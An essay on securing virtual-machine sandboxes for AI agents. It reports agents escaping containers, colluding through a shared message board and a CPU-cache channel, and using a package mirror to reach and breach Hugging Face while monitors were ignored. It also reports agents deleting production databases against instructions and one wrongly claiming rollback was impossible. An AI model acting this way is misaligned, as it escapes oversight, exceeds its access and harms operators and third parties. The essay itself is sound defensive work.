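*Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assumes that the operator can trust nothing inside a virtual machine, including its kernel. Defenders of guest root start from the same assumption. The guide covers five jobs that a hypervisor and its supporting software must do securely: keeping the virtual machines' memory and processor time separate, controlling access to devices, carrying out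 certain commands directly for guests designed to request them, creating and managing the virtual machines, and managing the hypervisor platform itself. A hostile guest can attack the memory separation, the devices and the direct commands just by running, but it should never be able to reach the management functions.

Even without escaping, a hostile guest may read other guests' traffic on the virtual network, impersonate them, or use so much of the machine's resources that they stop working.

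### Fewer devices

When a program in the guest saves a file, the guest's kernel sends a request to what looks like a disk. The virtual machine monitor on the host reads the request and carries it out on real storage. The monitor needs code to handle requests for every device it imitates, and an attacker may have written any of those requests. Leaving out a device removes the risk of a flaw in its code.

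This is the main difference between a general-purpose virtual machine and a minimal one. Agache and colleagues gave these figures in 2020:

| | QEMU (general-purpose) | Firecracker (minimal) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation devices | More than 40 | Network card, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller |
| System calls the monitor uses | Up to 270 | 24, plus 30 forms of ioctl |
| How the guest gets files from the host | Disk images or shared folders | Disk images only |
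| Moving a running guest to another host | Possible | Not possible |

Firecracker's keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code, its serial port about 250 and its disk about 1,400, so a reviewer can read all three in full.

Firecracker's designers left out shared folders for security, because sharing a folder exposes the host's large, complex file-system code to the guest. With a disk image, the guest runs its own file system and the host only reads and writes numbered blocks. Cowork's SharedRoot flaw depended on sharing the Mac's whole disk with the guest as files. An operator using disk images would have to attach the wrong disk to make a similar mistake. But developers can't watch the agent's edits appear in their own project folder.

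Some jobs need a physical device, such as a network card, for speed. Many of these devices read and write the computer's memory by themselves, so a guest that controls one could use it to read or change memory belonging to the hypervisor or another guest. Chandramouli therefore requires hardware that checks every such access against the memory assigned to that guest.

### Confining the monitor

Even a small monitor may have a flaw, so Firecracker includes a program called the jailer that restricts the monitor before the guest starts. The jailer confines the monitor to a folder that holds little more than Firecracker itself and the guest's disk image. It also hides the host's other processes and networks, removes administrator rights, and blocks every system call outside the short list in the table. An attacker who takes over the monitor is still inside something like a tightly restricted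 container, and has to break the host's kernel to get out. Each guest has its own monitor process, so taking over one doesn't directly expose the others.

A filter this strict would be useless around the agent itself, but Firecracker's developers know exactly which system calls their own program needs.

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* calls the jailer "highly recommended" and tells operators to run each monitor under a dedicated account without administrator rights. Firecracker applies its strictest system-call filter by default, and its developers advise keeping that filter in production. They also warn in the project's introduction that overall security depends on a well-configured Linux host.

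The jailer is optional, though. Crabbox, a tool for running sandboxes, can create Firecracker guests but doesn't yet support the jailer, and its setup check fails if a user tries to configure it. Customers of a product that uses Firecracker should ask whether it also uses the jailer.

### Patching the whole path

The developers of the kernel, the monitor or a helper library write a fix, a Linux distributor packages it, and the operator installs it on every machine. The fix doesn't protect a host until this last step, which is the only one most operators control.

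According to Agache and colleagues, Amazon patches Lambda's hosts by shutting each one down and starting another from an updated image, then checks that the whole fleet has the fix. In their experience, updating software in place leaves machines with slightly different versions. Replacing hosts is easier for Lambda because no guest lasts longer than 12 hours. An operator whose agents keep the same guest for weeks has to either interrupt them or move the running guest to another host, which Firecracker can't do. Keeping guests short-lived therefore helps secure the host, and also removes whatever an intruder left in the guest.

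Delays in installing fixes can greatly increase the risk to the host. Suppose attackers obtain working exploits for two published host flaws a year, and one hostile session in 1,000 tries to use them. An operator who takes 30 days to install each fix is exposed for about 16% of the year, so e is about 0.00016, and the host term for the shared server in the worked example is about $8 per session. Installing each fix in one day would lower e to about 0.0000055 and the host term to about 27 cents, below the 50-cent guest term. These figures are invented and exclude flaws that attackers discover before a fix exists.

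AI models may also increase the number of fixes. OpenAI says its model found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the journalist Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* Many may be harmless, but each real one needs a fix, and attackers can use a published fix to find weaknesses in unpatched machines.

### Neighbours on the same machine

Lambda runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs on each host. To keep them from affecting each other, Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor, limits how much network and disk capacity each guest can use. The monitor enforces these limits because Amazon doesn't trust guests to stay within them. The limits also reserve some capacity for the control plane, so a busy guest can't delay the commands that manage the host.

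Agache and colleagues recommend defending against side channels by turning off the processor feature that lets two programs share one core at the same time. They also advise against letting the host merge identical memory pages or guests share files, because a guest can learn about its neighbours from how quickly shared memory responds. Amazon applies all its recommended measures in Lambda, but the researchers acknowledge that the measures reduce performance and that some operators may reasonably skip a few.

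An operator can avoid much of this risk by keeping hostile workloads off shared hosts, but sharing saves a lot of money. Unrelated guests tend to be busy at different times, so a host with more guests needs less spare capacity for each. Suppose each guest uses one unit of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of one, and the operator wants enough capacity 99% of the time. If total demand is normally distributed, a host with 100 guests needs about 123 units, or 1.2 per guest, while a host with four needs about 8.7, or nearly 2.2 per guest. Separate machines therefore make the most sense for jobs the operator already has reason to fear, such as tests of a model's hacking ability.

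### Management interfaces and the stop command

None of this hardening helps if the guest can send commands to the control plane. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI's documentation for its o1 model. During a hacking test, the model found a misconfigured Docker management service on the test host and used it to read protected files. In the paper's own benchmark, models also found four unintended escape routes, two of which used default login credentials in the virtual machine around the container.

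Chandramouli recommends giving management traffic its own physical network card or, if that isn't practical, a separate virtual network behind a firewall. His guide leaves authentication on the host to other publications, but a separate network isn't enough without it, because an intruder who reached that network could send commands to every service on it. He also advises limiting each administrator to particular groups of virtual machines, which reduces the damage from a stolen login.

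Firecracker takes its management commands through a local socket on the host, so the operator doesn't have to open a network port for them. But the guest still needs some connection to the control plane. In Lambda, a process on the host passes each job to a small program in the microVM and receives the result. Agache and colleagues single out this connection as important for security because it links one customer's code to software that serves many customers.

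The command to stop a guest should also work without the guest's cooperation. An agent with root can ignore a shutdown request, but it can't prevent the host from ending the Firecracker process that runs the guest. Chandramouli points out that when a guest attacks the network, the operator has to disable that guest's virtual network card rather than the host's network port, because other guests use the port too.

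A Firecracker guest can also shut itself down by rebooting. A hostile agent might do this to destroy evidence in memory, so the control plane should record any exit it didn't order and keep the guest's disk for inspection. Nothing in the guest should be able to trigger a rebuild or choose the image it uses, since an intruder could then erase evidence or start from an image it had altered.

To rebuild the host itself, the operator needs to know that the machine is starting clean software. Chandramouli recommends attestation similar to a confidential VM's, but covering the host's own software from the firmware up to the hypervisor.

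### When the agent's loop runs on the host

The agent's decision loop is the program that takes the commands the language model proposes and has them run. If the loop runs in the guest, an attacker who takes it over is still inside the guest. In local Cowork sessions, Anthropic now runs the loop on the user's computer, outside the guest.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that give the model extra tools, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine's software changed. Some also had to run on the user's computer because they work with other programs there, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

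According to Anthropic, moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to code that the agent runs. The argument is sound for that code, but the virtual machine doesn't restrict tools that run on the host. A misled model can do damage through those tools without escaping the virtual machine. For them, the application's permission checks replace the hypervisor's protection.

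These checks are easy to get wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the program checks the path before following the link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead it to a file outside that folder.

The loop also has to read what comes out of the guest, including command output and project files, any of which an attacker may have written. Like an imitation device, it has to handle untrusted input, but in a much less predictable format. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind in Claude Code, which runs on the user's machine. A malicious project could run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder, because Claude Code read the project's settings too early. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making it wait for the user's agreement.

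Running the loop outside the guest also has a security advantage, because an agent with guest root can't alter the loop, its record of the session or any credentials it holds. An operator could keep that advantage and avoid most of the new exposure by running the loop in a restricted environment separate from both the guest and the rest of the host. The loop's tools would need to be restricted in the same way, which is awkward for a tool meant to reach the user's own database.

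### How containers have held

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, measures how well models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a known weakness, and the model succeeds if it reads a file on the machine outside the container. In most tasks the model has root in the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

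In the original tests, published in March 2026, the largest models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels.

That limit lasted about two months. The researchers added newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) instead of 2.5 million, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The larger budget probably accounts for some of the improvement. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, apparently because the attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's session. That is only true if the control plane treats an unexplained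 crash as a possible attack. If it automatically restarts the job on the same host, the agent gets another attempt.

The benchmark tests models on containers that already have a weakness, so it doesn't show how often real containers have one, or whether a model could escape from a container that is fully patched and correctly configured. The models also faced no monitoring, and the study didn't cover hypervisor escapes. Even so, many attempts in the original tests cost only about $1, so an attacker can afford to try many containers. The researchers advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

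### How an ordinary virtual machine held

In August 2026, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his Linux desktop. He counted three escapes.

For the first escape, the model used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel, but it crashed the host before getting out. Dinaburg counted the attempt anyway because he had no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more work. After he updated the kernel, the model escaped through a networking library whose known flaws his Linux distributor hadn't yet fixed. He then built the latest versions of QEMU and the library himself, with only the features he needed, and the model found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again.

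Faster patching by the operator would have prevented the kernel attack, but not the attack through the library, because the distributor hadn't supplied the library's fixes. The library's developers had repaired one of its two flaws as an ordinary bug, without issuing a security notice. No operator could have patched the unknown flaws. The minimal build didn't protect the machine either, which suggests that removing features from a large program is a poor substitute for starting with a small one.

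Several limits make the result hard to apply to a well-run server:

- The host was one developer's desktop, running an older release of Debian Linux.
- Dinaburg had switched off the host's protections against processor flaws. The model tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable.
- He started the agent on the host and let it log in to the guest, so it may have learned things about the host that an agent confined to the guest would have had to work out. He accepted the risk of cheating because he could inspect the final exploit.
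- The model had been built for hacking, and it worked for about 12 hours with no one trying to stop it.

Some of the host's protections did hold. The model found a vulnerable printing service on the host, but a Linux feature that restricts individual programs stopped it from completing the attack. Many developers run coding agents on machines much like Dinaburg's desktop.

This result makes an escape rate of one in 100,000 hard to justify for an ordinary virtual machine. If just one hostile session in 1,000 involved an attacker this capable, and that attacker usually succeeded, the escape rate e would be close to 0.001. The worked example uses that rate for its weaker boundary, where nearly all the expected loss comes from the host.

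### How Firecracker held

The same model didn't escape from Firecracker. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even a display adds to it. Firecracker has no display. But one model's failure on one machine doesn't show that escapes are rare. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says only that Firecracker provided "some containment" and that vulnerabilities remained.

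A complete escape followed in October. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the security researcher Paulos Yibelo gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker guest. He found the flaw during a sandbox security challenge run by the cloud company Vercel, and his team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets from guests, not in Firecracker or KVM.

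Firecracker relies on the host's kernel for networking, so its small size did not protect it here. Agache and colleagues chose to reuse Linux's components because good ones can take decades to get right and Amazon's staff already knew how to run them. In a separate discussion of virtualization, they cited a finding that few kernel bugs are in frequently used code. The code that handles ordinary network traffic is among the most frequently used in the kernel, yet Amazon listed affected versions going back to 4.4, which dates from 2016. The finding may still be right on average, but a single bug in this code was enough to allow an escape.

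Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, contrary to the production guidance. Amazon said the flaw didn't affect its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services. According to iTnews, the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over the Firecracker process. Yibelo's demonstration doesn't show whether the jailer would have stopped this attack. It might not have, because the flaw was in the host's kernel, which enforces the jailer's restrictions, and an attacker who can change the kernel's memory might be able to remove them.

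Linux distributions also released patches at different speeds. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels by the end of October, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs. An operator running SUSE or Ubuntu could have installed every update promptly and still been exposed two weeks after the announcement.

Specialists also disagreed about how much the attacker's privileges in the guest mattered. The Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker would need some privileges in the guest. If that assumption is right, withholding root might have hindered this attack, at least until the attacker found a way to become root.

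The most important untested case for operators is Firecracker with the jailer, on a fully patched host, against a capable model that starts inside the guest and has days to work. A useful test would repeat the attempt on several hosts and report both failures and successes. The Trail of Bits and Yibelo results also provide little evidence about the Apple and Microsoft hypervisors that local Cowork sessions depend on. Those hypervisors run on users' own computers, where nobody replaces the host from a clean image every time a fix comes out.

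## Services outside the sandbox that the guest may call

A guest that never escapes can still use every service the operator lets it call, such as a package mirror or a model provider's API. If a service has a flaw, the guest may also be able to misuse the service's own rights, which are usually wider than the guest's. For example, a mirror that downloads packages from the internet may give internet access to a guest that otherwise has none. Security engineers call such a service a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of a caller that shouldn't have it.

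A permitted service should therefore be held to the same strict standard as the hypervisor. Anderson's reasoning about programs that escape the access checks implies that a package mirror must be as trustworthy as the egress control if it can make connections forbidden to the guest. Most package services are large, general-purpose products that operators probably examine much less closely than a hypervisor.

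### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of this kind is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found in its models.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies for customers to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container with a command line, Python and a way to install packages, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. The agents therefore had a usable computer inside the container and limits outside it, much as defenders of permissive guests recommend.

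The containers had no direct internet access. They got software from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI explains that Artifactory had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages. Many workloads shared a credential for Artifactory.

In May, during training runs, agents that couldn't find a file they needed began leaving notes in Artifactory for other agents. The shared credential let them write there, so they didn't need an exploit. The notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory contact outside addresses. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights, and over the following days they ran their own commands inside the service.

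All this activity crashed Artifactory late on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline on July 5. By the end of July 6, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew were vulnerable and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet again. Later that day they rebuilt the message board by a different method.

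On July 9, two agents independently gained root in the virtual machine around their test containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through Artifactory, as agents had been doing since the previous day, so breaking out of the container had added little to its network access.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test questions. Over the next four days they exploited flaws in the company's systems and used login tokens that its users had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 production workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents in separate evaluations shared tokens and methods on the message board, so each could continue where another had stopped.

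The test gave them a reason to look for a way out. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Agents also used Artifactory to get into OpenAI's own systems. Starting on July 9, one workload replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with an image it controlled. Any guest that later requested the trusted image could have run the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. On July 19, agents broke out of one of the containers that ran Artifactory and gained root on the machine underneath. The same day, agents in another evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to become administrators again. The agents then gained administrator control of the surrounding cluster and read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged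 to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the agents reached Hugging Face on July 11:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw internet access that the rules forbade. Artifactory stayed in service for nearly six more weeks.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
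- On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders identified the evaluation that had caused it but treated the behaviour as acceptable for the test. After the crash, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had repaired the known flaws, but the same kind of agents returned to the same kind of service with the same unsolvable tasks.

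The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the 956 secrets and gained root on Artifactory's machine. Stopping the runs immediately might have prevented both. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

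### Which protections held

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Container around each test | Failed on July 9, when two agents gained root in the surrounding virtual machine |
| Outbound controls on that virtual machine | Held against a direct connection |
| Removal of the shared credential and the known route to administrator rights | Held until July 13, when agents became administrators through a different flaw |
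| Artifactory's limits on outside requests | Failed on July 8 |
| Separation between evaluations | Failed, because agents exchanged messages, tools and credentials through Artifactory |
| Container and machine that ran Artifactory | Failed on July 19 |
| Monitoring | Raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but OpenAI stopped the evaluations for good only after the last |

OpenAI describes no attack through a hypervisor. It also says that the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

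The incident partly supports the case for permissive guests. The outbound controls were outside the guest, and they still worked against an agent with root in the surrounding virtual machine. The service that failed belonged in the strict class but wasn't protected strictly enough. The incident also shows a drawback of permissive guests, because an agent that can install anything needs a large package service to install it from. A guest with fixed software could have done without Artifactory, although some of the tests presumably needed it.

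### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from these research environments after July 20. In its plan of action, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, and tries to prevent them from using it to take over the rest. The plan has little on credentials, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in force when nobody is using them.

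| Area | Changes |
|---|---|
| Network access | High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They may use only a cached-content service, and only where a task needs it. Other workloads need case-by-case approval to use it, including for live pages. |
| Control of the network rules | Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits or opening new routes. |
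| Credentials | New workloads no longer receive the shared package credential. Fewer accounts have standing privileges. |
| Confined execution | High-risk or untrusted code runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines. One layer of network isolation applies at the sandbox and another at the cluster. |
| Supporting services | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that guests can still reach. |
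| Detection | More sensors on host machines, tripwires designed to catch intruders, and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to test the controls. |

The ban on reaching the internet through another service addresses the July failure most directly. OpenAI doesn't say in the plan whether each workload now has its own credential for the remaining services.

In September, soon after the new arrangements began, the network controls failed again, also through a permitted service. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up the network addresses that belong to names. This time the response took minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then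 paused its frontier training.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages where agents practise searching and browsing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack these new boundaries.

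Even an offline environment needs some outside services. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) ("OpenAI built a 'fake internet', and two isolated AIs secretly passed messages through the CPU cache") explains that the machines still had to send out performance metrics and logs and to check identities. In the tests, agents got the metrics service to contact outside addresses for them. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems its tests found. Within about six months, agents had turned three routine functions into ways out: package downloads, name lookups and metrics. Operators with similarly capable agents can probably expect the next route to use an equally routine function.

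OpenAI also replayed its records of the July incident through the monitors it runs today. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the company ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. Monitors built after an incident also have an advantage in detecting it. The 30 minutes appear to be counted from the July 9 escape, but Artifactory had been giving agents internet access since July 8, so an alarm on its outgoing traffic could have sounded a day earlier.

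In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) writes that every job must have an approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and that the software running the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue. OpenAI put the check in that software because research code changes too often to rely on for safety. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to their models. On July 19, though, the delay was five and a half hours, and most of it came before anyone gave an order. A separate rule may matter more in such a case, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

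OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published later that month, concludes from the Hugging Face incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". The company still depends heavily on sandboxes during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave.

### Data that left Cowork through an approved address

In OpenAI's case, agents made a service do something it wasn't meant to do, whereas in the Cowork leak described earlier, the service and the virtual machine both worked as intended. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list of permitted destinations, even though the files went into the attacker's account.

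Anthropic's engineers, who had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, now recommend thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that the guest gains every function the address offers. In this case, permission to contact Anthropic's API also let the guest upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

The same reasoning applies to most allowlists. Docker warns that the default list for Docker Sandboxes has broad entries, such as one for all addresses ending in googleapis.com. That entry covers many Google services besides AI models, so an operator who thinks it covers only the models has granted far more access than intended. If a guest can reach a storage service at one of those addresses, an attacker may be able to receive files there.

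An allowlist entry should therefore specify the account and the operation as well as the address. For example, it could allow downloads from one repository rather than all access to the code-hosting site. The session-token check that Anthropic added to Cowork restricts which account can be used. The same proxy blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, because such requests might have made Anthropic's API a confused deputy, as happened with Artifactory.

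Entries that allow only specific operations take more work, because somebody has to find out which operations a job needs, and the entry can break when the service changes. A proxy that checks operations also exposes more code to attack, as NVIDIA's gateway does. A list of addresses is probably enough for a guest that has only a copy of public source code, but a guest with private documents needs entries restricted by operation.

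### Rules for a service that many guests share

JFrog's lesson from the incident was to assume that "any accessible resource will be found and used". The two cases suggest five more specific rules for operators.

**Each guest should have its own credential.** The administrator takeover in June began with OpenAI's shared credential. Sharing a credential also makes an investigation harder, because every guest appears in the logs as the same user, and it stops the operator from cancelling one guest's access without cancelling everyone's. But individual credentials help only if the service rejects requests without one. On July 9, after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential, the rebuilt Artifactory still issued access tokens to anonymous users.

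**A service should expose only the operations a guest needs.** To install software, a guest needs to search for packages and download them, but not to upload files, install plugins or create accounts. OpenAI tried to restrict requests on July 5 and 6, but agents could still write to the service two days later. A safer approach is to put the service behind a small gateway that accepts a short list of operations and refuses everything else. The gateway should be separate from Artifactory's own permission system, because the agents defeated that system.

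**The operator should limit the service's own outside connections.** One of the first addresses agents reached on July 8 was a public bug tracker, which a package service has no reason to contact. A firewall that allowed Artifactory to reach only the public package collections would have blocked that request, and probably most of what followed. The operator also has to keep the service from controlling the firewall, since agents used stolen credentials on July 19 to set up new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud.

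An operator can go further by splitting the mirror into two machines. The first downloads approved packages from the internet, and guests can't contact it. It copies the packages to the second, which serves the guests and has no internet connection. A guest then can't trick the mirror into making an outside request. But an agent can't get a package from the mirror until someone has approved it, which brings back some of the friction that permissive guests are meant to remove.

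**Guests should not be able to write where other guests can read.** A shared writable space lets one guest replace what others install, and lets guests share discoveries. Suppose 10 hostile sessions a day use a service, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out through it. About every 100 days, one will succeed. If guests can't communicate, only that session gets out. But if it can leave instructions for the others, and the operator takes 30 days to notice, about 300 more hostile sessions will know the method. These numbers are invented, but Artifactory's message board worked this way.

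Agents can still communicate without shared storage. In OpenAI's October tests, agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical machine exchanged messages through the processor's cache, although Huxiu notes that most of those tests included hints. Such a channel is presumably slower and less convenient than a message board. Shared writable storage is usually there to hold a cache of compiled code. Each guest that needs such a cache can have a private one instead, though some work will be repeated.

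**Unusual use should raise an alert and, by default, stop the guest.** Normal use of a package mirror varies little, so a guest that creates an account or requests an address outside the package collections stands out. On June 26, agents created two administrator accounts in Artifactory, and OpenAI doesn't mention finding any until July 5. An alert on each new administrator account would have been easy to add and would rarely have been a false alarm. The June 27 alert suggests that the default response matters as much as the detection. In a disposable coding session, a false alarm only forces a restart, so the control plane can stop the guest first and let a person investigate afterwards. Stopping a long training run is much more disruptive, so an automatic stop is harder to justify.

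OpenAI's Artifactory broke all five rules in May. The third would probably have helped the most, because it would have kept most of the harm within OpenAI's own network even if the other four had failed.

### Credential proxies

Many services require credentials, which are easy to steal if they are kept inside the guest. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have helped.

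A credential proxy keeps such secrets out of the guest altogether. A typical one works as follows:

1. The guest sends a request without a real secret, or with a placeholder in its place.
2. The proxy, outside the guest, decrypts the request and identifies which guest sent it.
3. It checks whether that guest may contact that destination and, in a stricter design, whether it may perform that operation.
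4. It adds the real secret and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.
5. It passes the reply back to the guest, ideally after checking that the reply doesn't contain the secret.

In local Cowork sessions, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token that has fewer rights and that Anthropic can cancel separately.

A proxy that replaces any credentials the guest supplies would also have prevented the Cowork leak. The attacker's key would never have reached Anthropic, so the files would have gone into the user's account.

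An intruder can still send any request that the proxy permits, but the proxy can record the misuse, and stopping the guest ends it. A stolen secret would keep working until somebody revoked it. Docker's forwarded SSH agent has the same strengths and weaknesses. A guest can use the agent's signatures to log in to any machine that accepts the developer's key and is reachable under the network rules. Docker turns on this forwarding automatically if the developer's computer has an SSH agent set up in the usual way.

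The proxy is an attractive target because it stores many guests' secrets and processes requests that an attacker may have written. Suppose 1,000 guests each use a token whose theft would cost $1,000, and 1% of the guests turn hostile. If each guest holds its own token, the operator can expect to lose 10 tokens, or $10,000. If one shared proxy holds all 1,000, a hostile guest that breaks into it can steal them all, a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is again $10,000 if each of the 10 hostile guests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in, so the shared proxy is safer only if the chance is lower than that. The more guests share the proxy, the lower the chance must be.

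If each guest instead has its own proxy process that holds only that guest's token, a break-in exposes one token and the threshold no longer applies. This works only if the processes are well separated from each other. Together they also use more memory than a single shared proxy. Tokens that expire within hours reduce the loss under either arrangement.

A credential proxy is also often custom software, like the allowlist proxy that failed at Anthropic, and a failure could expose far more.

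### Tool servers on the host

MCP servers that run on the user's computer, like those Anthropic moved out of Cowork's virtual machine, usually have the user's permissions. Docker tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host.

A guest that can call a server on the host can do whatever that server's tools can do there. A tool that only reads one calendar gives the guest very little access, but one that runs any command gives it the user's whole account, and a microVM around the agent then protects almost nothing on that computer. The user may not notice the difference because both tools are installed the same way.

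The rules for shared services also apply to tools. A database tool can log in with an account that can only read the tables the job requires. A tool that doesn't need anything on the host can run in its own guest. In Docker Sandboxes, central policies on which tools an agent may call apply only if an organization has turned on the governance features. An individual developer's main protection is therefore to choose tools carefully.

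Tools that run on someone else's servers don't need rights on the host, but Anthropic points out that they can change at any time after the user has approved them. With a local tool, the user can read the code and pin the version. Anthropic recommends trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first. This can expose a tool that is harmful from the start, but not one that becomes harmful later. The user therefore has to rely on limiting what data the agent can send to a remote tool.

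## Backups, shared files and other state that outlives the guest

An operator who gives an agent root depends heavily on being able to delete the guest and start again, because the agent may have changed anything inside, including the tools for listing changes. Starting again works only if a clean copy of the work exists somewhere the guest couldn't alter. Deleting the guest also leaves in place any files it has already passed to the host or to other guests.

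In two well-documented cases, coding agents deleted live data without breaking out of a sandbox, using access that people had left available to them.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software for its users. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production (live) database, and said this "should never be possible".

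The agent therefore had write access to live data that its work didn't require, and the ban on changes seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and he wrote in his post that the rollback had worked. According to documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes as well as code. The agent was wrong, and a user who had practised a restore would have known that.

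Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a backup with one click. The separation is the most useful of these changes because it removes the access that made the loss possible.

### PocketOS, April 2026

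PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent that deleted it was running in the code editor Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and, with a single request, deleted the volume, which held the production database.

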